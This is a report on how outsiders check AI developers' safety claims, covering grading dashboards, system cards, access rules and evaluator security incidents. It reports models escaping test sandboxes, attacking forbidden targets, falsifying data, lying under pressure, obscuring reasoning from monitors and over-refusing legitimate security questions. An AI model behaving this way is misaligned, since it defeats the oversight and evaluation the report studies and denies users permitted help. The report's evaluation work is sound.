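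Lonkar recommends setting a separate pass mark for each critical measure and ranking only the systems that pass them all. The comparison should use the upper confidence bound on the error rate, so that a system can't pass merely because the test was small. If the Index required at least 50 on SOSBench, only Anthropic and OpenAI would pass, even before allowing for sample size. Someone would still have to defend the choice of 50, but readers could see it and dispute it.

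### What users said they understood

Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard freely and then rate 13 statements from 1 to 5. They recruited people who were easy to reach, so the group may not resemble the journalists, policy analysts and members of the public the dashboard is meant for.

| Statement, in brief | Ratings of 4 or 5, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| I know whether a higher score is better or worse | 20 |
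| I understand what the score represents | 20 |
| I can tell whether I am seeing the average or the worst case | 17 |
| I can easily find the sources, methods and limitations | 15 |
| I understand how the capability weights are determined | 14 |
| I can tell a missing measurement from a poor result | 12 |
| It is clear that one overall score can't show an organisation is "safe" | 12 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 |

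At least ten people felt they understood whether a higher or lower score was better but didn't feel they understood the score's limits. This misunderstanding is the one most likely to make a grade falsely reassuring, and easier navigation alone probably wouldn't fix it.

The survey measured only what people said they understood. Someone who wrongly thinks that an A− for CBRN means a model has no knowledge of weapons might still rate their understanding a 5. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Asking users what they can conclude from a particular grade, and counting the correct answers, would be a better test.

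### What the dashboard adds for a reviewer

A reviewer can open each grade and find the benchmarks behind it, with a short description of each and a link to its source. The reviewer can then see, for example, that Google's B− includes a D−, or that the loss-of-control grade depends on one questionnaire. The same tests also cover competing companies' models, a comparison that a developer's own safety page seldom offers.

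WMDP, a diagnostic multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, is scored in reverse, so a low score means that a model knows a lot. Every company got an F or F−. Emmerson and colleagues leave WMDP out of the CBRN grade because they want to measure willingness to help. Including it would lower Anthropic's CBRN score from 85.7 (A−) to about 60 (C+). Including or excluding it is defensible, but the A− is evidence that Anthropic's models usually refuse, while the WMDP result shows how much they might reveal if someone got past the refusals.

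Another diagnostic test checks whether models answer legitimate security questions. Anthropic had the highest score on cyber offence but the lowest on this test (54.6), and Mistral had the reverse (98.8 on this test). Some of Anthropic's advantage on cyber offence may come from refusing too much. This caution raises the overall grade, which does not show how it hinders people who defend computer systems.

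With the public code and data, reviewers can do what the sliders don't allow, which is to move a benchmark to another risk, add a new one or rerun the tests on a later model. The public page doesn't display harmful answers, so a visitor can't judge individual cases there.

### What it cannot add

No setting on the dashboard can reveal a harm that none of the benchmarks test. Emmerson and colleagues cite Bench-2-CoP, which compared existing benchmark questions with the Code and found substantial gaps. Averaging only the available tests amounts to assuming that the model would do about as well on an untested harm as on the tested ones.

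Missing measurements can do even more damage when they look like results. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026) described an earlier index that gave each of 14 models four equally weighted scores. In one column, eight models scored between 0 and 2.3, and most of the others scored above 79. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.24 in that column and got a C overall, with 61 points. Its other three scores average about 80, enough for an A. The page labeled the data preliminary but gave readers no way to tell whether the low scores came from real failures or faulty runs. A later version of the page omits the column, although the text still describes four dimensions.

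Readers can also mistake a company's grade for a rating of models that nobody tested. Anthropic's grade in the Systemic Risk Index is based on tests of Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Google's is based on tests of Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma 4 31B. Neither grade is direct evidence about the companies' most capable models. A reviewer checking a claim about Claude Fable 5 would have to run the tests on that model, with the safeguards named in the claim.

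The grades also come without a margin of error. If a benchmark has 63 independent pass-or-fail items and a model scores 60 out of 100, the standard error is about six points, nearly the width of a grade band. The overall score is more precise because it combines many benchmarks, but xAI's lead of 0.3 points over Z.ai is still too small to mean much. Even a perfect result on 63 items would rule out only failure rates above about 5%, so it could not verify the example claim that a model gives harmful help on fewer than 1% of requests.

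### Other independent ratings

Two other projects from July 2026 rate some of the same companies by very different methods. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers the same nine companies but grades how they manage risk. Seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators, including outside testing, whistleblower protection and plans for controlling future systems. Anthropic and OpenAI again came first and second, with a C+ and a C. But xAI, third in the Systemic Risk Index, came seventh with an F, partly because the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

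Those grades depend heavily on the reviewers. Each reviewer could choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute published only averages, so readers can't test other weights as they can with EuroSafeAI's sliders. Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The institute warns that it can't verify companies' statements and often can't tell secrecy from poor practice.

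*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a leaderboard from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, that estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat a model's safeguards. Defeating them means finding a reusable method that works on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a given area. Among four models, the cost varied more than a hundredfold. xAI's Grok 4.5 had the weakest safeguards. They were cheapest to defeat in cybersecurity, an area where xAI had earned a B in the Systemic Risk Index.

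These results are compatible because a model can refuse most reworded requests and still comply with someone who searches systematically for a weakness. A buyer worried about determined attackers should therefore give more weight to FAR.AI's result. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard a floor, since a model that withstood its attacks might fail against others.

Dashboards can differ on whether a higher or lower score means safer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a risk index that averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked safest with 33.6, a score that would have earned a D+ from EuroSafeAI.

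## What company safety pages and system cards show and omit

Outside groups such as EuroSafeAI can grade only the models they can use. Developers can also test unreleased versions, remove safeguards and read a model's reasoning. They then decide which results to publish in system cards and on summary pages that cover many models.

### What the pages contain

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) opened with four types of test: requests for disallowed content, jailbreaks, factual errors, and conflicts between instructions from different sources. OpenAI describes the results as a partial snapshot and tells readers to consider them alongside its system cards. Its *Deployment safety* page lists recent cards, which by November 2026 included separate addenda for updates to existing models.

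Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) summarises the system card of each model the company has released. The edition online in late November was dated October 2, so it did not cover Claude Fable 5.2. The system cards are much longer. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that the card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had 122 pages, about two of which covered outside evaluations. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised it on three days that month.

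| | OpenAI's hub at its launch | Anthropic's hub, October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | OpenAI models side by side | One entry per released model | Astra, with earlier models for comparison |
| Dates | Last update | Month of each release | Publication date and a log of changes |
| Configuration | Some details, such as no web browsing | Often API or claude.ai, and whether extra safeguards were on | Often with or without safeguards, and reasoning effort |
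| Run counts | Rarely | For many tests | For some tests |
| Prompts | Names of public benchmarks | One open-source test and some public benchmarks | Some public benchmarks |
| Transcripts | None | None | Short excerpts and summaries |

Some entries on the hub are detailed enough for a reader to check the arithmetic. In a test of Claude Fable 5.1, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 computer tasks. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, which gives the published rate of 0.07%.

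Other entries are less complete. Claude Haiku 5.5 answered all 300 harmful requests about elections safely. If those requests were an independent random sample, the result would put the upper limit on the failure rate just below 1% with 95% confidence, which is enough to support the example claim in that one category. In longer tests on claude.ai, where a simulated user repeatedly tried to get round the rules, the model responded appropriately throughout 98% of conversations. Anthropic doesn't state the number of conversations on the hub, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the 98% figure.

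These pages are still detailed by the standards of the field. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. About 75% had some safety information, but often only a general warning with no test method or observed failures. A model's download count had almost no relation to how well its developer documented it.

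### Why they are useful

Readers can use the pages to see whether a company's models are improving. Anthropic tested how well its small models resist prompt injection, malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails. On the same benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 83.2% of the time against Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% against Haiku 5.5. Figures from different cards are much harder to compare. OpenAI warns that scores in earlier cards generally aren't comparable with Astra's, because it changes its policies, graders and test sets.

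Critics can also hold a company to what it has published. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that it gave only to selected partners. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for managing dangerous capabilities, requires it to publish a discussion of risk when it releases a significantly more capable model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that partners had the model well before Anthropic published that discussion on April 7. Part of its evidence is a passage in Anthropic's risk document about the order in which people got access. Anthropic might answer that early access for partners isn't a release, but outsiders could raise the question only because both the policy and the risk document were public.

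Outsiders can also base their own tests on a published one. Anthropic's test of political even-handedness is open-source and has 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing viewpoints. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% through the API with no added instructions, a setup any paying customer can use. A reviewer could rerun the test, but another Claude model grades the answers, and the hub doesn't identify which one.

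The companies do publish some unwelcome findings. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what its reasoning text reveals, which makes the model harder to monitor. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report described an unreleased model, Model 2. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Someone who read only the hub, which covers released models, would not learn this.

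### What the summaries leave out

The company chooses which subjects to highlight as well as which results. Anthropic released three models in September and October 2026, and their hub entries highlight different subjects. The entry for Sonnet 5.5 highlights political bias and honesty, the one for Haiku 5.5 elections and misuse of agents, and the one for Opus 5.5 eating disorders and attempts to escape a test environment. A reader who wants to know how honest Haiku 5.5 is has to look in its system card. The wider field has long been selective too. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) cites a finding that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but evaluations of leading models used only 12 of them.

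Summaries can also omit unfavourable findings. On the hub, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as "somewhat more honest" than its earlier models. In the system card, Anthropic adds that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows system prompts that tell it to assert things it knows are false. Both statements can be true, since they concern different situations, but the hub's entries for the model include only the favourable one. They also omit an incident, rated low severity by Anthropic, in which Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in an outside tester's sandbox to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic doesn't consistently leave out such findings, since its hub entry for Sonnet 5.5 reports that the model did worse under pressure than Sonnet 5.

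Companies can also rearrange these pages. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents, recorded that OpenAI removed several links to system cards from its safety page and added a "Load more" button. The links may have moved behind the button, but researchers who rely on such pages should keep copies.

### With and without safeguards

A developer can test a model before or after adding safeguards, and each result can be misleading without the other. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) calls the helpful-only model "pre-mitigation" and the version that customers use "post-mitigation". Bowen and colleagues set out four possible combinations of results.

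| | The released model refuses reliably | The released model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably low risk, even if anyone can download the weights | May be safe now, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| **Dangerous capability found** | May be safe behind an API if the safeguards hold and the weights stay secure | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

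Few of the companies reviewed had published test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for its o1 model. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, even though customers could easily remove them by fine-tuning the model on data of their choice. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3.5 for weapons risks but did not define the term or report the released model's results. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails", yet the models still refused requests. It published only one sentence about its weapons tests on Llama 3.1, saying that it had found no meaningful help for attackers. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for its V3 model.

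*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on four models. Without access to the pre-mitigation versions, it measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions from WMDP that were harmless enough for them to answer. It then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
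|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous on the knowledge test alone. If we consider only refusals, o1 looks much like Claude and Gemini, although it would be more useful to someone who got past its safeguards. The table is better evidence for publishing both figures than for judging any of the four models, because answering multiple-choice questions is very different from making a weapon, and Bowen and colleagues say their cut-offs between high and low risk were arbitrary.

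Some newer system cards report results for more than one configuration. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks where they could do something harmful, such as make an unauthorised payment. Without instructions about when to ask the user for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a harmful outcome 18.8% of the time and Astra 3.4%. With the instructions, which are the default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. If OpenAI had published only the default results, readers would have seen a gap of 5 percentage points instead of 15, and would not have known how much the instructions lowered Sol's rate.

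The same card's main jailbreak tests leave out the filters that protect the product. They are good evidence about the model's training but probably overstate how easily a customer could get harmful help.

Results from different companies are also hard to compare. Both Anthropic and OpenAI report results on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic reports that attackers defeat GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, while OpenAI reports 27.0%. Anthropic's version of the benchmark had 1,130 attacks and OpenAI's had 1,810, and the settings may also have differed. Readers therefore can't tell which model is safer by comparing OpenAI's 8.5% for Astra with Anthropic's 2.0% for Claude Opus 5.

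### Tests that have reached their ceiling

Once every recent model scores close to 100%, a test can still catch a serious drop in safety but can't show which model is safer. OpenAI calls this "saturation" on its hub, and wrote in the GPT-5 system card that its standard test of disallowed content no longer usefully detected small changes. Anthropic had the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6, so it wrote harder requests that hid the user's bad intent. The model still gave harmless answers to more than 99% of them.

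OpenAI replaced the old tests with conversations from real use, chosen because earlier models handled them badly. Models still have room to improve on these, but OpenAI points out that the failure rates are higher than ordinary users would experience. Neither type of test was designed to measure the rate of harm in daily use, but a reader may mistake a score on the new tests for that rate, or a score on the old ones for proof that a model is safe.

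### Safety scores that track capability

A safety score can also rise because the model has become generally more capable. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues called it "safetywashing" to present such gains as progress on safety. They combined models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one measure of capability, then checked how closely safety benchmark scores correlated with it. Many, including TruthfulQA scores, correlated closely, while others, such as scores on some tests of bias, did not. A developer could improve its scores on the closely correlated benchmarks just by training a larger model.

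For example, on a factual test reported on Anthropic's hub, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Sonnet 5 but also slightly more wrong ones, though it could have declined to answer. Its overall score, which weighs right answers against wrong ones, went up. Anthropic reports all of this, but someone who saw only the overall score might conclude that the newer model made fewer false statements.

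Ren and colleagues later built MASK, a benchmark meant to separate honesty from knowledge. It compares what a model says under pressure with what it otherwise appears to believe, so ignorance doesn't count as dishonesty. Sonnet 5 lied 3.1% of the time on MASK, and the more capable Mythos 5 lied 8.6% of the time. Because the ranking doesn't just follow capability, MASK is better evidence about honesty than a test of factual accuracy.

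Scores can reflect things other than capability. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, longer replies have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria. GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and Astra 56.9 before OpenAI adjusted for length. After the adjustment, Astra scored 58.3 and GPT-5.5 scored 56.5. OpenAI published both sets of scores and the size of the adjustment, so readers can see that the ranking depends on whether length is taken into account.

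A score that correlates with capability can still be useful, since a model that knows more medicine may well give fewer dangerous answers. But such a score gives little evidence of whether the developer's safety work made any difference.

### Results from another version

A company can also present tests of one model as evidence about another. To check the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic recruited several outside testers, who mostly tested Opus 4.8 with very similar filters. One of them, Trajectory Labs, found a way to make Opus 4.8 exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The results are evidence about how easily an attacker could get past the filters, but not about how much damage the more capable Fable 5 could then do.

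Another partner tested the launch version of Fable 5 and got no harmful help from single messages, even with 30 public jailbreaks. That is direct evidence about the released model, but Trajectory Labs had succeeded through repeated trial and error, which a test of single messages would miss.

Sometimes the mix-up is an editing mistake. In the hub's entry for Fable 5.1, a paragraph under a heading about coding agents compares an unsafeguarded Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 "across both scenarios" without describing them. The same paragraph appears in the entry for Mythos 5, which identifies the scenarios as political influence campaigns. A reader of the Fable 5.1 entry would therefore get results about a different model and topic.

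### From a score to a conclusion

OpenAI states at the top of the Astra system card that the model is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. One piece of evidence comes from very hard hacking tasks with an easier target planted outside the area the model was allowed to attack. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

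The UK AI Security Institute, whose results appear in the same card, tested Astra on simulated hacking challenges that seemed to leave internet access open by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. So a perfect record on OpenAI's test didn't carry over to a fairly similar one. The institute doesn't know how much Astra's suspicion that the targets were simulated explains its behaviour. The published results don't include Sol, so OpenAI's comparison may still be right.

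In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100, a roughly 200-fold difference. But at the highest reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in about half of Apollo's samples, and Apollo had only three days for its tests. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing that judgment, but it does not appear in the overview.

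### The Claude Mythos Preview documents

Anthropic published a long system card and a separate risk assessment for Mythos Preview, and outsiders also evaluated the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues use the release as an example because they consider it the most cooperative disclosure to date.

Anthropic's published results show which tests it ran and how the model did. On CyberGym, which has more than 1,500 tasks about known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview succeeded 83% of the time and Opus 4.6 67%. Outsiders could rerun the test on Opus 4.6, but not on Mythos Preview unless Anthropic gave them access. Mythos Preview had also saturated nearly all of Anthropic's existing cybersecurity benchmarks, so the company relied more on the model's performance against real software, for which outsiders have no standard score.

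Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) the day after publication, removing a quotation from Opus 4.6 that it had misattributed to Mythos Preview. Readers could not have caught the mistake from the card alone, but the original transcript would have shown which model produced the quotation.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) is more useful for checking the reasoning. It sets out ways Mythos Preview could cause harm, then discusses evidence such as monitoring during training and the model's ability to keep secrets. Anthropic argued that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model, and concluded that Mythos Preview had no "unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Redwood Research questions whether the conclusion follows from that argument. It does seem too strong, because a model without any coherent hidden aim could still behave badly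 in situations that nobody tested. Redwood also considers models at this level unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any case. A reader could therefore agree that the risk was low without believing that the tests had established it.

The evidence behind the argument is harder to check. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that its staged attacks had tested only one key component of its monitoring system. Outsiders could not have known this before then, and it affects how much they can trust the monitoring. Vishwarupe and colleagues add that key sections of the risk assessment remain redacted.

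They also cite evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and by CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. These give readers a second opinion that Anthropic did not write. But they cover only some of the model's abilities and can't confirm the redacted parts of the risk assessment, and readers without access to the model can't repeat the AI Security Institute's tests.

### A proposal to require reproducibility

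Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require more from papers that claim an advanced model is safe enough. They argue that in most of machine learning, researchers expect more openness as a claim becomes more important, but that the reverse is often true in AI safety. They cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which developers averaged 40 out of 100. The index also found that no major developer had adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

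Authors would submit a list of their safety claims. For each claim, they would state the scope, the material needed to check it, how much of that material they would release, and any doubts due to limited access or later changes to the model. The rule would cover models above the computing thresholds in EU or Californian law. It would also cover any paper that reports tests for certain dangerous capabilities, whatever the results, so authors could not avoid the rule by training a smaller model.

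Some test material is too dangerous to publish. Weapons questions with good answers could help someone build a weapon, and anyone could copy and use a working jailbreak. The GAO withheld its prompts for this reason. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that some material should stay private, so they would allow confidential review and give less weight to claims that fewer people can check.

Authors might exaggerate the danger of publishing to avoid scrutiny, so reviewers could challenge the level of secrecy authors request. The Association for Computing Machinery set a precedent by awarding separate badges for research material that is public and for material that reviewers have examined.

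This seems a good answer to the objection, which applies to only part of an evaluation record. An attacker gains little from learning the model version, the number of runs, how the company treated failed runs or why it chose a threshold, yet cards often omit these too. When the results themselves are sensitive, Bowen and colleagues suggest that the company should at least say publicly whether the model crossed a threshold set in advance, and give the details to a government body.

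The proposal's weakness is that a conference has no authority over system cards, which companies publish on their own websites, and a company that disliked the rules could stop submitting papers. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that system cards cite conference research and that regulators use that research when they write standards. Any effect on the cards would be indirect.

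## Costs, security risks and rules that decide who gets access

Developers decide how much outsiders may see, and some of their reasons for refusing access are good. Publishing records and opening a model to live queries both create risks, and deeper access usually increases the potential losses.

### What each kind of access exposes

A published evaluation record can leak private data, trade secrets, test answers and dangerous instructions. Competitors can also train models on published reasoning text. Once other people have copied a record, the developer can't take it back.

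A company can withdraw live access more easily than records, since it can close an account or limit its queries. But live access lets users make new requests, whereas a record contains only what the model has already produced. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to prepare a cyberattack. They add that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, including its size, and that someone who can retrain a model or study its filters may learn how to get round those filters. Even ordinary customers can collect enough answers to train a cheaper imitation.

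The model may also cause damage during a test. Some cybersecurity tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two outside testing partners in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity evaluations. It blamed the test configurations and controls, combined with the models' growing abilities.

| Access | Main risks | Possible protections |
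|---|---|---|
| Scores and dashboards | Few, beyond revealing a weakness | Leaving out sensitive details |
| Published records | Leaks of private data, dangerous answers, test questions and reasoning text | Redaction, or release to approved readers only |
| Live access with safeguards | Misuse, imitation, stolen keys | Filters, query limits, account closures |
| Live access without safeguards | Direct help for attackers, damage by the model during a test | Vetting, isolated test systems, temporary accounts |
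| Internals | Theft of weights or design secrets | Company machines, supervised visits, secure hardware |

The British defence and security institute RUSI (2026) consulted 39 experts to develop a fuller matrix of access types and their risks. *Position* (2025) argues that outside evaluation of closed systems requires privacy for both developers and evaluators, because evaluators need to protect their test questions.

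### METR's two security incidents

Evaluators who hold keys and confidential transcripts become targets. METR (2026) described two incidents from that year, which it considers near misses. It believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either.

In March, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server. The control page was on the open internet behind a Google login, but a flaw in the page's AI-written code silently turned the login off for several days. An attacker found the page and asked an agent for its API key, the credential that lets a program use a company's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of free credits that the model's developer had given METR.

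METR failed to notice partly because its own evaluations use so many tokens that heavy traffic and odd error messages seemed normal. METR wasn't paying for the credits and had no way to set a spending limit on the key. The key gave access only to public models, so the attacker got only what a paying customer could buy. A key to a model without safeguards would have been much more dangerous, but METR had not given this researcher one.

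In early May, METR learned from a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to gain access to frontier models. They scanned its public services for weaknesses, tried to log in with stolen credentials and sent phishing messages to staff, using AI agents to automate much of the work.

Around the same time, METR's public transcript viewer had a serious bug that could have let someone retrieve unpublished evaluation results. METR had meant to keep only results from non-sensitive models in the viewer's database, but had accidentally included some from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had probed the same part of the viewer in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

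After the tip, METR took nearly all its public services offline. A few days later, it was still unaware of the bug and restored the vulnerable part of the viewer. It has since moved its public services to a system separate from its internal ones.

This risk came directly from openness, because the viewer existed to make evaluation records public. A publisher can reduce it by releasing a separate copy of the chosen transcripts instead of connecting a public page to a working database, but that doesn't help if the transcripts themselves contain something sensitive.

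METR's data classification system puts transcripts that include hidden reasoning text in the same sensitivity category as keys to unreleased models. Only trade secrets and similar information, such as training methods, release dates and internal incidents, rank higher. A developer that refuses to publish reasoning text is therefore treating it much as an independent evaluator would.

### What evaluations cost and who pays

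*Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, reports that evaluating several agents on one benchmark, ExploitBench, cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits. That doesn't include the cost of engineers to set up and maintain the tests. The budget that paid for the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard in 2025 may now cover only a few agents on one demanding test.

The credits stolen from METR were worth $600,000 over three weeks, or nearly $29,000 a day, and this didn't stand out because METR was so used to heavy usage. Reading long records can also be expensive, as it was in the Hugging Face investigation.

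Providing access also takes up developers' staff time, since employees have to vet visitors, set up accounts and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms so that the two sides don't have to negotiate from scratch. These measures would probably help small evaluators most, which have few staff to spare for negotiations.

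Free credits make expensive tests possible, but the developer can stop those tests by withdrawing the credits. For this reason, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts credits from a provider as only partial control. The paper examined who controlled the computing power, model access and funding in twelve African evaluation projects. Projects that designed their own tests but depended on others for these resources were at most partly independent. This result follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which includes being able to continue without a provider's approval.

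Three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes had a similar division of labour, in which the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili for one exercise, but the published documents don't show it running any models. An institute in that position can help decide what a test includes, but it may not be able to repeat the test when a new model appears.

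### Models without a public endpoint

The public often can't query a company's most capable model. After training a model, the company needs time to test it and build its filters before release. Some models, such as Mythos Preview, go only to selected partners at first. Others, such as the research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, are for internal use.

Keeping a model private limits misuse by outsiders, but it also prevents outsiders from detecting a dangerous ability before release. Charnock and colleagues point out that even after release, query limits may keep outsiders' samples too small to reveal one. A private model can also do damage from inside the company, as the Hugging Face attack showed. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use as well as products.

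Until a model is released, the public depends on documents from its developer and reports by evaluators the developer has chosen. Even those evaluators may not be allowed to say anything about the model. Transluce, a research organisation, explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will have access to at least one internal-only model, but that its agreement bars it from publishing results about such models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report and could act on a serious finding, but the public might never learn about it.

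### Terms of service and safe harbours

Someone who tests a released model is usually a customer and has to follow the provider's terms. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023, now archived) banned reverse engineering, sharing login credentials and "model extraction" (copying a model through its outputs). Such bans protect companies from theft, but they can also restrict researchers who want to share an account or study how a model works. A provider may have trouble telling a safety test from an attack, since a researcher checking whether a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon sends the same request as someone who wants the weapon.

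Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or receiving legal threats. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" in which companies would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Protection from suspension probably matters more to most researchers day to day, because a company can end a study overnight by closing an account, without going to court.

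Companies already make similar promises to people who look for security flaws. In a 2023 version of its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, OpenAI promised to treat good-faith research as authorised under US anti-hacking law and to waive contract terms that would interfere with it. Researchers could test only permitted systems and had to keep any flaw secret until OpenAI allowed them to publish it, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

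That arrangement doesn't suit many safety tests. A flaw in a login system is less dangerous if the company can fix it before attackers hear about it, so delaying publication makes sense. But if a researcher finds that a chatbot often gives teenagers harmful advice, parents have a reason to know before the company fixes the problem. A broader safe harbour would need different rules for publishing findings like this.

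A safe harbour for researchers would also need conditions, because an attacker could claim to be a researcher. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting only people who follow established good practice, so that victims of real harm still have someone to hold liable.

### What laws and standards grant

The EU's Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, has unusually detailed provisions on outside access. In its section on monitoring released models, signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released versions. The evaluators should also get the model's reasoning text and the version with the fewest safeguards, where these exist. Signatories also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators meet certain conditions, such as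 not misusing people's data. This form of safe harbour doesn't cover everyone with an account.

For evaluations more generally, the Code calls for "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Charnock and colleagues say the Code doesn't explain what this means in practice, so they propose three Access Levels.

| Proposed level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
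|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| 2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| 3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues believe these levels match the Code's three descriptions of appropriate practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. They expect the match to change as practice improves, and the levels have no legal force. Level 1 can be considerably deeper than an ordinary customer's access because they define black-box access broadly. Evaluators currently get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 business days.

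US state laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Neither law gives independent researchers a right to test a model. At the federal level, the companies signed a voluntary pledge at the White House in September 2026 to work with outside auditors or evaluators. NPR reports that the document signalled there would be no government regulation for now.

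Evaluators have also written their own standards, such as AEF-1 from the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, evaluators need enough computing power and time, and they must at least be able to make open-ended queries and ideally have access to the model's internals. They must also be able to choose their own methods and decide how to present their findings. The AI Evaluator Forum says METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters, but the standard can't force developers to give anyone access.

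The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, while the Access Levels describe what evaluators receive. Assurance Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI. At Level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors would see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Level 4 would allow auditors to rule out significant deception by the company.

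### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company and can see material that it doesn't publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea in a September 2026 essay, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". The White House pledge that followed was weaker, because companies could fulfil it by giving evaluators much less access.

On September 18, more than 100 researchers and other experts signed an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum setting out five minimum conditions. Evaluators should control what they write and have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, allow them to be open about their methods, findings and terms, and protect them from retaliation, including loss of funding. Evaluators should have the same access as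 senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff.

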